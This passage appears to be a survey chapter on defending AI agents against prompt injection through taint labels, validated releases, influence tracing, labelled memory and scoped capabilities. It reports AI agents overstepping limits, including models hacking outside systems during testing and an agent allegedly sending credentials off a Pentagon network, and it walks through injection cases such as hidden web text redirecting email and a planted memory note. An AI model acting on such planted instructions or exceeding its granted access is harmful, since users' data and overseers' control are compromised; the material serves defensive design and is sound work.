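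Without explicit releases, untrusted data can gain authority by accident, which Santos-Grueiro calls *authority laundering*. Suppose a stranger's comment on a software project contains the word "approved". The agent summarises the comment and later copies "approved" from its own summary into the approval field of a tool call. The word now looks like the agent's own conclusion, but nobody with authority has approved anything. Repetition can have the same effect, so *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a rule that a value from a planted instruction gains no authority by reappearing later in the history.

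### A file path from a build log

Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, sorts data and destinations so that laundering fails. Writable context, *W*, is anything an attacker could have written or influenced. A protected field, *X*, is any part of a call that selects, authorises or directs a side effect. CXI's rule is

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*

where *D* is a *typed release*, a validated value that is good for one destination field only.

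Take an agent that has to repair a software project after an automated build fails. The build log names the file `src/login/session.py`. The agent needs that path, but the log is writable context, because anyone who can add code or tests to the build can affect what it prints. The path reaches the tool call in five steps:

1. The model reads the log and proposes the path, which is still untrusted.
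2. Trusted code converts the path to a standard form and resolves it against a trusted copy of the project. A path that climbs out of the project's folder fails here.
3. The code checks that the path is within the scope the policy allows.
4. It issues a release of type `FilePath`, which records the value's source, the code that validated it, and the one field it may fill, `file_path`.
5. Before the file changes, a gate outside the model checks that the release matches the field.

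The gate blocks the call if the model puts the same path into a shell command or uses it to choose what the next build runs, because the release doesn't cover those fields. The model also can't use the log to choose the tool or mark the change as approved.

The attacker still has some influence over which file is named, because a doctored log can name any file that passes the checks and the validator can't determine which file caused the failure. If 4,096 files qualify, the attacker controls up to 12 bits. CXI limits the damage by requiring separate authorisation for the file's new contents, since code is itself a set of instructions. The attacker's influence would matter a great deal if naming a file were enough to change it.

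The agent can also quote the failing log line in a comment for the developers without a release. CXI treats the quotation as *opaque data*, which the agent may copy into a designated field but which grants no authority. The word "approved" can therefore appear in a comment but has no authority in an approval field. If a bot that can take actions later reads the comment, the quotation becomes writable context again for that bot. The summary in the running example should be treated the same way if the manager has an agent reading her mail.

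Checking a call's format cannot replace these checks. A format check accepts "approved" in an approval field regardless of where the text came from. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, format checks alone let an unauthorised action through in all 192 cases.

### Four routes to a release

Suppose the user asks the agent to send the summary to a colleague, Lisa Wong, and the only address the agent has is in an email from someone using that name. The developer could lift the label on the address in several ways, which differ in who can be fooled and in how much the email can influence the call.

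| Route | Who could be fooled | Influence that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow output type | The model that extracts the address | Any well-formed address |
| Validator | Whoever maintains the list or rule it uses | A choice among the values it accepts |
| Scoped certificate | Whatever procedure issues the certificate | As much as that procedure allows, but only in the named roles |
| Human approval | The person approving | Anything the person accepts |

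A narrow type keeps out an instruction disguised as an address, but it can't distinguish one address from another. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tested attacks that exploit this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In one, an impostor writes from a Gmail address containing Lisa Wong's name to try to obtain a confidential sales report. They also ran ten of their hardest tasks on current commercial models. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack, but Claude Sonnet 5 sent the report to the impostor in two of them. A type check would have accepted the address both times.

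A second language model might seem a good judge of whether the value is right, but the value itself can contain an argument. Seip and colleagues give the example of a software package whose name is a string of hyphenated words declaring that it is the right package. They use a validator built on a stricter principle, *robust endorsement*, under which the value can't influence its own test:

1. A component that has never seen the value works out what it should be, using trusted sources only.
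2. Ordinary code compares the two and requires an exact match, after minor differences in format are removed.
3. If they match, the value becomes trusted.

For Lisa Wong, the trusted source is the user's contact book. The impostor can make the comparison fail but can't get another address accepted, so at most one bit passes. If several answers are acceptable, the planner can list them in advance. A list of five gives the attacker a choice worth about 2.3 bits.

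The validator is only as reliable as the source it checks against. Seip and colleagues accept a package name's presence in the Ubuntu archive as good evidence, since only trusted maintainers can add packages there, but reject its presence in PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, where anyone can register a name. They still use the code-hosting site GitHub as a reference in some checks, although anyone can publish there, because they found no other way to complete those tasks.

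On 78 tasks in which an attacker substituted one plausible value for another, 43.6% of the attacks succeeded in at least one of three runs against an unprotected agent running Qwen3.8-27B. With robust endorsement and the other defences, none succeeded, and the agent completed 50.9% of the tasks, compared with 53.4% without protection. The defences reduced completion much more on tasks with no attacker. It fell from 58.3% to 30.6% on a small set of desktop tasks and from 90.9% to 50.5% on a set of web tasks, partly because many of these tasks depend on information that no independent source can confirm.

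A scoped certificate limits where a released value can go. A PACT certificate names the failed check it excuses, the procedure that issued it, the roles it covers and the maximum trust level the value can have. The value keeps its full list of sources, so later checks can still detect, for example, that it came from an email. CXI's typed releases are narrower, since each is valid for a single field. Neither approach protects against a bad decision by the issuing procedure. *Causality Laundering* (2026) therefore argues that whatever lifts a label must be outside the model's trust boundary and resistant to manipulation. It suggests making each release an auditable grant tied to specific values.

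Human approval is the most flexible route. If a user wants a laptop that meets some condition, and the only information about that condition is in the seller's description, no contact book or registry can verify it, but the user can decide whether to believe the seller. She can also be fooled. One of the tests by Seip and colleagues includes two accounts with the display name "Alice Kim" and different usernames, so she couldn't tell which account a prompt to "add Alice Kim" meant. Prompts must show the exact value and where it came from, and be rare enough that she still reads them.

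### Releases that involve secrets

Endorsing a value makes it more trusted but no less secret. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small programming language for agents, the `endorse` operation can't lower a confidentiality label. It also has no effect inside a branch that untrusted data selected. If a program endorses an address only when an untrusted email contains the word "urgent", the address stays untrusted, because the sender controls whether the endorsement happens.

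Declassification needs the same protection. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) explain that an attacker must not influence either the decision to release a secret or the choice of which secret to release. In the earlier sales preview example, Alex could tell the agent to send Marco the figures if Alex has the authority to share them, but Marco's email asking for them can't count as permission.

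They also warn that endorsing a value can expose someone else's secret. In a sealed-bid auction, Bob submits "Alice's bid plus one" without ever seeing Alice's bid. The auctioneer's system computes the number and accepts it as Bob's, so Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Their remedy, *transparent endorsement*, forbids endorsing a value that depends on information its supplier could not have seen.

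An agent that compares suppliers' quotes could make the same mistake. Suppose one supplier writes that its price is a dollar below the lowest competing offer, which is $10,000. A model that can see all the quotes fills in $9,999. An ordinary validator would accept this value because it has the right type and falls within any reasonable range. The developer can prevent this by having the quarantined model read each supplier's email in a separate query that contains no other quotes.

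## How far taint spreads: through the model, memory and other agents

Giving each supplier's email its own query works because a model can't use a quote it has never received. Most tasks are harder to split. When several texts share a query, any word of the input may influence any word of the output, and the output contains no record of which ones did. The conservative join rule gives the answer the labels of everything the model read. This is safe, but it lets a single web page taint a whole conversation.

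### Too much taint and too little

*Over-tainting* means marking data as tainted when the source did not influence it. Suppose the user has her agent summarise the web page and then, in the same conversation, asks it to message her husband the time of her dentist appointment. The time comes from her calendar, and the page did not influence it. The join rule still marks the message as untrusted, so a policy that requires trusted influences will block it.

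*Under-tainting* means failing to mark data that the source did influence. A developer tired of blocked messages might decide to mark only text that the agent copies from the page. That would catch `review@press-desk.example` in the `to` field, but it would miss paraphrases and influence that leaves no text behind. For example, if the agent reads the hidden line's claim that the legal department must receive a copy, it may look up the department's address in the staff directory. The address then comes from a trusted source, although the page caused the agent to use it.

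Models do many things with their input besides copying it. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, examined 9,083 pairs of inputs and outputs from 4,154 real Python files that call language models. They sorted the pairs by how much of the input survived:

| What survives | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The wording | A phrase from the question reappears in the answer |
| The meaning | "Fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
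| The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| A signal | A product review becomes the score "4" |
| Nothing visible | The instruction "You are a helpful assistant" leaves no trace |

They point out that marking every output as tainted floods developers with false alarms, and that dropping the marks misses real flows. Their own method filters out the kinds of input that rarely survive and has a language model check the rest. On 353 pairs labelled by experts it reached an F1 of 0.923. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two shares: how many of the alarms are correct, and how many of the real flows the method finds.)

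That result is useful for finding bugs in ordinary programs, but the lower rows of the table are not necessarily safer for an agent. A score of "4" is enough to trigger a purchase, and an instruction can determine who receives an email without leaving a visible trace in it.

### Leaving irrelevant text out

Removing some of the input and running the model again is a more reliable way to get a less restrictive label. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues propose giving an output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, it looks for a subset of the messages that accounts for the answer, then has the model write the answer again from that subset alone. The new answer is about as useful as the old one, and its less restrictive label is accurate because the model never saw the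 other messages when writing it. In tests with an agent, the method improved in more than 85% of cases on a baseline that predicted the label by introspection.

Finding the subset can take many attempts. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, estimate that Siddiqui's method needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of labels with four to six levels. Their own system, RTBAS, makes a single guess and arranges things so that a wrong guess is harmless:

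1. A *dependency screener* reads the conversation and picks out the regions that the next step seems to need.
2. RTBAS joins the labels of those regions into one label, ℓ.
3. It hides every region whose label is more restrictive than ℓ allows.
4. The model writes its next tool call from what remains.
5. If the tool's policy doesn't permit ℓ, RTBAS asks the user whether to go ahead.

For the dentist message, the screener should pick the user's request and the calendar entry, so RTBAS hides the web page. Both picked items are trusted, so the agent can send the message without RTBAS asking the user about integrity.

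If the screener wrongly picks the page as well, the user gets an unnecessary question. If it overlooks a region that the task needs, RTBAS may hide that region and the task fails. In both cases, if the page's words reach the model, the page's label reaches the call. An attacker may still fool the screener, which reads the page, and so affect how much the model sees, but that influence is much narrower than writing the call.

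Zhong and colleagues built one screener from a language model and another from a small neural network. The network uses *attention scores*, which reflect how heavily a model draws on each part of its input. In testing, it classified regions correctly only 81% of the time. The system doesn't rely on the network for security, so these errors mostly affect how often the agent fails or asks for help.

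On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, it lost less than 1% of utility with the language-model screener and 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. Utility fell most on Slack tasks, with completion rates of 22% and 33%, because many of them require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on it. No screener can fix that, because the page is relevant to the task. RTBAS skipped suspicious calls in these tests, but a real user could have approved some of them.

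The screeners' reduction in needless questions is clearer in 37 tasks about private data. A system that asked before every call did so needlessly in 11 tasks, the language-model screener in three and the attention screener in six. Each screener also failed to ask in four tasks where it should have. Because RTBAS hides the data that the screener leaves out, such a mistake would probably make the task fail rather than leak data. The extra work roughly doubled the time and cost of an average banking task.

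### Measuring influence in bits

Hiding the page doesn't work when the task is to summarise it. A developer would then want to know how much of the page reached each part of the call, since the page should affect the body of the email but not the recipient. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this, called Geometric Information Flow.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes a probability for every possible next token. GIF measures how much the next token, *Y*, would reveal about small random changes, *U*, to the embeddings of one passage, the *span*. This quantity, called the flow, is the *mutual information* *I*(*U*; *Y*). It is zero if the changes make no difference to the next token and grows as the span's influence on the token increases.

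Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model. Štorek and colleagues therefore replace the model, in the neighbourhood of the actual prompt, with a simple channel that multiplies its input by a matrix and adds noise. The information passing through that channel has a formula:

GIF(τ) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

Here τ is the size of the random changes (their variance). Each λᵢ measures how far the output probabilities move when the embeddings change in one particular direction. The main theorem is that

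*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF(τ) + *o*(τ) as τ → 0

where *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ does. The proof assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the prompt, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

In one example, an agent screens applicants for a job that requires five years' experience. An applicant with too little experience plants an instruction in his CV to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF measures 82 bits of flow into the recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the remaining text. In another example, an agent turns private notes into a public comment that names a neighbour but omits the neighbour's address. GIF assigns the address zero flow, while an attention-based measure gives it 9%. The join rule would have given the comment the labels of all the notes.

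The theorem's bound is only *local*. It covers tiny changes to the existing text, but an attacker makes large ones, such as replacing a harmless sentence with an instruction. Even a score of zero has this limitation. If an agent acts only on emails containing the word "urgent", tiny changes to some other word may have no effect, but replacing that word with "urgent" would change what the agent does. So a low score is evidence that a passage had little influence, but it doesn't prove that the attacker had little control.

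The working detector falls further short of a guarantee than the theorem does. It estimates the λs by random sampling, ranks the input tokens by influence, and uses a language model to classify that influence as harmful or not. It also needs access to a model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. Štorek and colleagues found that a small open model could stand in for one 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy, but the proof then applies to the small model and not to the one that runs the agent.

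GIF does well as a detector. In AgentDojo runs from six models, it scored a successful attack above a harmless run about 91% of the time, compared with 84% for an attention-based method like the one in RTBAS. On a benchmark of privacy leaks, the figures were 75% and 57%. These tests gave the scoring program the location of the planted or private text, which a real deployment wouldn't have. GIF might be safest as the screener inside a system like RTBAS, which hides the unselected text, so anything the screener wrongly leaves out can't affect the model.

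### Tracing influence after the fact

GIF examines one model call at a time, and an agent may make dozens. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, trace influence across the whole run with a system called NeuroTaint. It works from the agent's log after the run is over. From the log it builds a *provenance graph*, in which the nodes are tool calls and the links record where data went. For each call with a possible side effect, NeuroTaint then proceeds as follows:

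1. It finds every untrusted source with a path to the call, including paths through stored memory.
2. It looks for the source's content in the call's arguments. It checks for a unique marker that it added to the source earlier, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning.
3. If it finds none, it tests for influence on the agent's choice. It replaces the source with a neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports a flow.

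The last step could catch the email to the legal department, which text matching would miss. But it relies on a model's prediction about another model. NeuroTaint also removes sources one at a time, so it may miss an instruction that an attacker plants on two pages, because either page alone is enough to produce the call.

To test the system, Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them untrusted content really does influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint achieved an F1 of 0.928, and a baseline modelled on FIDES achieved 0.522. The table gives the number of correct verdicts for the main types of scenario:

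| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint correct | FIDES-style baseline correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent copies text from the source | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Agent rewords the text over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Source influences only the agent's choice | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence crosses sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source and call both present, but no influence | 140 | 139 | 46 |
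| Source and call on the same topic, but no influence | 14 | 0 | 5 |

NeuroTaint is clearly good at telling real influence from coincidence in a log, except when the call only resembles the source in topic. It raised a false alarm in all 14 such scenarios, out of 16 false alarms in total. An agent that reads several articles on one subject and then writes about it would presumably trigger it often.

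The comparison with FIDES deserves less weight. The baseline treats a path from a source tool to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence, which is cruder than labelling individual values, as the real FIDES does. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, well above the baseline. Of the baseline's 92 misses, 40 came from four frameworks on which it raised no alarms, which suggests a poor fit with those frameworks more than a weakness in label tracking.

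NeuroTaint also differs from FIDES in timing. FIDES checks a call before it runs, so a refused email is never sent, while NeuroTaint reports on an email that has already been sent. Running NeuroTaint's checks before the call would still not guarantee protection, because it missed 13 of the 200 real flows. Cai and colleagues fixed their scenarios in advance, so nobody was searching for wordings that would evade the detector. A real attacker could keep trying different wordings, since NeuroTaint's code is public. The join rule blocks far too much, but no wording on a page can make it drop the page's label.

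An audit is still useful for finding the cause. A blocked call shows that something untrusted was in the conversation, while a path through the graph identifies the page responsible and any notes the agent made from it, so the developer knows what to delete. Adding a language model as a second reviewer can also reduce false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed NeuroTaint's alarms to decide which actions were unsafe, false alarms fell from 16 to none, but misses rose from 13 to 21.

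### One sentence in long-term memory

The gap in those results is widest when influence crosses sessions or agents, where the baseline found only five of 30 flows. The web page in the running example shows why such flows are easy to miss.

Suppose the agent reads the page on Monday and saves a note to its long-term memory: "Summaries of articles from this site go to the review desk, review@press-desk.example." The attacker's instruction is no longer in white text or in its original wording, and it now looks like a record of the user's preferences.

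On Thursday the user starts a new session and asks the agent to summarise another article and send it "to the usual people". The new article is harmless. The agent searches its memory, finds the note and puts the review desk's address in the `to` field.

If the application stored Monday's label only with that day's conversation, the label was lost when the session ended. The memory tool then returns the note as the user's own data. Thursday's checks may all work correctly and still treat the address as trusted, so the email goes out. The attack on ChatGPT's memory also depended on text from one session taking effect in later ones.

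The label therefore has to be stored with the note, in a field that the model can't edit. The code that writes the note must save the label, and the code that retrieves the note must restore it. For its audits, NeuroTaint attaches labels to stored items and saves its graph between sessions. In one test case, an agent stored a confidential revenue forecast and used it in a report three days later, and NeuroTaint could still connect the report to the forecast.

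*SPA*, the system that plans before running any tool, uses stored labels to block calls in advance. It saves each result with a description and a label, and the planner can see only the description. If Monday's result was an invoice and Tuesday's request is to pay it, the planner can see that an invoice exists but can't read it, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't alter the plan. The account number returns during execution with its original label, so a payment tool that requires trusted input will reject it. All this depends on the description being trustworthy. If a model wrote it after reading the invoice, the hidden instruction could reach the planner through the description.

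*SPA* reports results on a version of AgentDojo that spreads tasks over several requests. With label checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, again mostly because of rejected plans. When an earlier result was available in memory, the agent still retrieved it 89.9% of the time, compared with 95.4% without the checks.

A memory system must preserve labels when it reorganises its contents. When it merges two notes, the result needs the join of their labels, and when it splits a document into passages, each passage needs the document's label. Ordinary tools can also lose labels. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that is allowed to send private data in messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. If the agent sends a secret to the user and then reads the message back, the secret is no longer marked as secret.

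### Handing the sentence to a second agent

Suppose that on Thursday the user's agent doesn't send the email itself but passes the job to a separate mailing agent: "Send this summary to review@press-desk.example." The mailing agent hasn't seen the web page or the note, only this request. If it treats requests from other agents as if they came from the user, it will send the summary to the attacker's address on the user's authority.

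So the label has to travel with the message too. The software that runs the first agent should attach it as a separate field, with one label for the address and another for the summary. The mailing agent should not rely on a sentence in the message that says the address is safe, because an attacker may have fooled the model that wrote it. The mailing agent also needs a reason to trust the label. For instance, it can accept labels from software run by the same company and treat all other messages as untrusted, whatever their labels.

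The label "trusted" may also mean different things to different agents. A user may trust her own notes completely, but her manager's agent has no reason to trust them. The sets of readers and writers described earlier work better between agents. If the address arrives marked "influenced by the user and the owner of this website", each agent can apply its own policy to those names. Agents that share a folder need the same information about its files, perhaps in a common ledger.

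### When the origin is unknown

Some data will be unlabeled because old notes predate the tracking system, some tools return no labels, and other companies' agents may not use them. The application has to choose a default for handling this data.

RTBAS treats unlabelled text as trusted and public. This default keeps the agent useful when developers have labelled only the dangerous regions, but losing a label then has the same effect as a deliberate release. An attacker who finds a tool that drops labels doesn't need to defeat any check. With the opposite default, a lost label leads to a refusal or a question, which somebody will notice and can fix. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults, applied to data. By the same reasoning, data of unknown origin should count as secret as well as untrusted, since nobody has established who may read it.

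*Agent-Sentry* applies part of this idea by checking the source that the agent states for each argument. A value is "unverifiable" if its source is unknown or untrusted, or if the stated source doesn't contain it. If the agent claims that the user supplied the review desk's address, a search of her request will show that she didn't. This definition is useful because a value whose origin is missing or misstated is trusted no more than one that the agent honestly reports came from a web page.

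When its initial classifier is unsure about a call, *Agent-Sentry* compares sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, with a list from earlier harmless runs. If a value is neither on the list nor verifiable, the system doesn't automatically refuse the call but has a language model decide whether it fits the user's request. Overall, the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections on AgentDojo and a related benchmark while allowing about 95% of harmless runs. The paper concedes that the language model can't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one. Calls can also skip these checks, because one version of the initial classifier uses fixed rules and allows any call that matches none of them.

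## Capability scoping: limiting what an agent may do

Taint labels don't help when every value in a call comes from a trusted source but the call is still too broad. For example, the model might interpret "my manager" as the whole management mailing list. Preventing that email requires limiting what the agent may do, regardless of why it tries.

A *capability* is a grant of permission that specifies an operation, a resource, limits on use and an expiry. One capability for the email agent might allow `send_email` to send a single message without attachments to `manager@company.example` within the next ten minutes. Trusted software issues the grant and stores it where the model can't edit it. Before each call, the software looks for a grant that covers the call and refuses the call if it finds none.

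Most agents run with looser limits. The table compares three common limits with a capability, using the example of the email that the hidden line redirects to the review desk.

| Kind of limit | What it specifies | Does it stop the hijacked email? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool allow-list | Which functions the model may request | No, because `send_email` is on the list |
| Role | What anyone with a certain job may do | Only if the role bars outside addresses, which would also block ordinary work |
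| Ambient authority | Nothing beyond what the agent's account or process can do | No, because the user's account can write to anyone |
| Capability | One operation on one resource, with limits and an expiry | Yes, because the grant names only the manager |

An allow-list or a role is still useful as an outer limit because it is simple to write and inspect. But it applies to every task the agent performs, so it permits more than the one email to one person that the user wanted.

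### Ambient authority

*Ambient authority* is permission that a program has merely because of the account or process it runs in. A program that a user starts from her terminal can usually read every file she can read. Nobody chose those permissions for the task, and the program doesn't have to state which ones it is using. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) that coding agents such as Claude Code often get access to an entire project folder, including any passwords and secret keys stored there.

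A disputed report about the Pentagon describes the same problem on a larger scale. Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, writes that WIRED cited unnamed sources who said an Accenture contractor had connected a sensitive Defense Department system to a personal Claude Code account. The contractor gave the agent login credentials with administrative access so that it could write code and set up cloud servers, and the agent ran on the network for two months. It also needed the internet for its work, and it appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to a third-party website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit.

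If WIRED's account is right, the contractor gave the agent far more access than the job required. The agent needed permission only to write code and create servers. Trusted software could have held the password and logged in on the agent's behalf, so the agent would have had no password to send.

Anthropic has confirmed an incident with a similar cause. Kelley (2026), in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*, reported that three Claude models had internet access by mistake during security evaluations, and that each took a different approach to hacking outside systems. Limiting network access to the test machines would have prevented the models from reaching those systems.

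The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is harder to classify as a case of excessive permission. According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, a fake job interview led an engineer to install malicious code, and the attackers then used that engineer's machine to exploit an internal AI tool. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that, by the company's account, internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of its wallet engineers. The tools may have been able to reach those devices themselves, which would be a clear case, or they may only have given the attackers useful information. Either way, someone who takes over a user's machine can use whatever authority the AI tools give that user, without having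 to deceive a model.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the classic misuse of ambient authority in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company ran a compiler on a computer that it shared with its customers. The company let the compiler write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

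The compiler had authority from two sources. The company let it write in the system folder, and the customer asked it to write to a file. When it opened the billing file, it used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request, and the operating system couldn't distinguish between the two sources. The remedy, suggested by the paper's subtitle, *or why capabilities might have been invented*, is to require customers to pass a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer without a capability for the billing file then can't choose it as the output file.

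Like the compiler, the email agent uses its own authority to write to an address that someone else supplied, in this case the page's owner. In a capability system, the page can still contain any address, but the address doesn't give the agent permission to write to it.

Mellafe Zuvic found that current agent toolkits share the compiler's weakness. Developers using them often treat two controls as one. *Capability gating* decides which tools the model is offered. *Per-call authorization* decides whether a particular call, with its actual arguments, may run for this user in this session. The three audited toolkits provide only capability gating by default. LangChain lets developers attach code that observes each call, but that code cannot reliably block one. Stripe's toolkit lets developers choose the permitted actions and restrict the account key, but it passes on whatever amount, currency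 and customer the model supplies.

The gap matters most for cheap models. Mellafe Zuvic tested 12 low-cost models suited to high-volume work. The test used planted text that presented the forbidden action as part of the task. On average, these models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models.

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's checkpoint, fills the gap with a policy that lists the permitted values for sensitive arguments. In the simulated merchant account, the policy permitted only one payout account, so ScopeGate refused the attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic then let an attacking model see the reason for each refusal and try again, for 40 rounds. The model made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. The other 11 were malformed or harmless. In tests with two low-cost models, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to establish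 an error rate.

A list of permitted values is not enough when many people share one agent. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds to any account on a list of all its customers' accounts. The agent could then refund Ann's order to Bob's account, because Bob's account is on the list. To prevent this, the permission has to tie the amount, order and destination together, for example by allowing a refund of up to $40 for Ann's order only to the card that paid for it.

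### A grant for one task

Specific limits on an agent depend on its task, which the developer doesn't know in advance. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* proposes IntentCap, a system that gives the agent new grants, called *leases*, for each task. A lease covers one operation on one object, with its arguments, a budget, an expiry and a limit on further delegation.

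Each field of a lease has one kind of source that may fill it:

| Source | What it may supply |
| --- | --- |
| The user's request | The goal, the chosen objects, the permitted destinations and any approvals |
| Workflow instructions, such as a manual | The procedure |
| Tool descriptions | What the tool accepts and which credentials it uses |
| Files, web pages and tool results | Observed values |

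In the paper's example, a user selects two PDF files and asks the agent to turn their tables into spreadsheets, then to file one issue (a report in a software project's task list) in the repository `org/proj`. The lease for the last step comes about like this:

1. Trusted software records the most that the user has authorised: the two files, the one repository and one issue.
2. A language model proposes a lease for `create_issue`. It copies `org/proj` into the repository field and points to the place in the user's request where the name appears. The PDFs may influence the issue's text.
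3. A deterministic checker confirms that the name really is there and that the lease is no wider than the user's authority.
4. The agent files the issue, and the lease expires.

If a PDF contains hidden instructions to use `attacker/repo`, the model may well propose a call that does so. The checker refuses the call because that name isn't in the user's request. It also refuses calls that result from innocent mistakes, such as when the model takes a table heading in the PDF for a repository name.

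IntentCap accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events that its developers replayed from four benchmarks, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. When they removed the distinction between sources by merging all four into a single "trusted context", the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the rules about which source may fill which field.

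These were recorded events, so no attacker was reacting to the defence. The developers left three topics for future work: attacks on a complete running agent, adaptive attacks on the lease-writing step, and the delay that the checks add.

### When a grant should end

A lease that expires on first use works for sending an email, but other permissions have to last longer, since a coding agent may open the same file many times. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies permissions that outlast the need for them and proposes a system called PORTICO to withdraw them.

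PORTICO uses a written *contract* for each task. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file, one test file and the command that runs the test. The contract allows it to request a second source file, `serialization.py`, if the work requires it.

1. The agent tries to read some notes on packaging. PORTICO refuses, because no rule in the contract covers them.
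2. The agent asks for `serialization.py`. PORTICO finds a matching rule and issues two *handles*, one for reading the file and one for writing to it.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO takes this as the end of the episode, cancels the handles and removes them from the options the model sees.
5. The agent tries an old handle again. PORTICO refuses, because the handle belongs to a closed episode.

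The request in step 2 can only select a rule that the contract already contains, so it creates no permission by itself. Reopening the episode requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase of the work, and the agent cannot reopen it by asking again.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. The two completed the same tasks and made identical decisions until each grant ended. After that, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed all 10. In a further test of late writes, PORTICO prevented all six forbidden changes from taking effect, while the version without revocation let all six through.

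The contrast follows almost by definition, because a system that never revokes permissions will keep accepting old ones. The more useful finding is that revocation did not reduce the number of tasks completed, although this result comes from a small set of tasks, each with a contract that specified when the permission should end.

Choosing when a permission should end is the hard part. A time limit is the simplest rule. *The Agent Access Model*, a design proposal by Silverlock from the internet company Cloudflare, gives the example of permission to read three named database tables for the next ten minutes. But the limit has to be long enough for the slowest legitimate run, so in most runs the permission lasts longer than the agent needs it. Ending the permission on an event, such as a passing test, fits the work more closely, but an agent can then keep the permission by keeping the test failing.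 A developer can set both a time limit and an event, and end the permission at whichever comes first.

Withdrawing permission to read a file doesn't remove the file's contents from the conversation, so labels have to limit where the contents go next. If the agent makes several calls at once, a write approved just before revocation could take effect just after it. PORTICO's tests handled one request at a time, and Santos-Grueiro notes that a parallel version must either put the operations in strict order or check the handle again immediately before the side effect.

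An agent's permissions can also shrink during a task. Silverlock proposes a "trust ratchet", which removes permissions once the agent has read protected data. In its example, a finance agent collects a payment company's report, compares it with internal ledgers and posts a summary. Once the agent has protected data, it can no longer reach the payment company or outside support, but it can still post to the finance channel. The lost permissions return only in a newly authorised task.

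### Smaller grants for sub-agents

Agents often pass part of a job to another agent, and the simplest way to do that is to pass on all of their permissions as well. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a system in which a grant can only shrink as it moves from one agent to the next. They write a grant as

*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩

where *h* is the holder, *p* the purpose, *L* the labels on the data that the holder may carry, *O* the permitted operations and *S* the permitted destinations. The number *d* is how many more times agents may pass the authority on, and *r* records whether the grant has been revoked. An agent may issue a child grant only if

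*p*_child lies within *p*_parent

*L*_child ⊆ *L*_parent, *O*_child ⊆ *O*_parent and *S*_child ⊆ *S*_parent

*d*_child < *d*_parent

Purposes are text strings with a hierarchy, so `page-summary/send` lies within `page-summary`.

Suppose the user's agent reads the page and writes the summary, then asks a separate mailing agent to send it. Their grants might look like this:

| Field | The user's agent | The mailing agent |
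| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | `page-summary` | `page-summary/send` |
| Data it may carry | The page and the summary | The summary |
| Operations | Fetch, summarise, send, delegate | Send |
| Destinations | The user and the manager | The manager |
| Further delegation | Once | None |
| Limits | One page, one email | One email |
| Expiry | Ten minutes | Two minutes |

If the hidden line causes the user's agent to request a mailing grant that includes the review desk, DelegateGuard rejects the request before the mailing agent starts work, because the parent grant doesn't include that destination. If the line survives into the summary and misleads the mailing agent, DelegateGuard blocks the email. The mailing agent can't bring in a third agent. If the user cancels the task, revoking her agent's grant also revokes the mailing agent's, even if the job is still queued.

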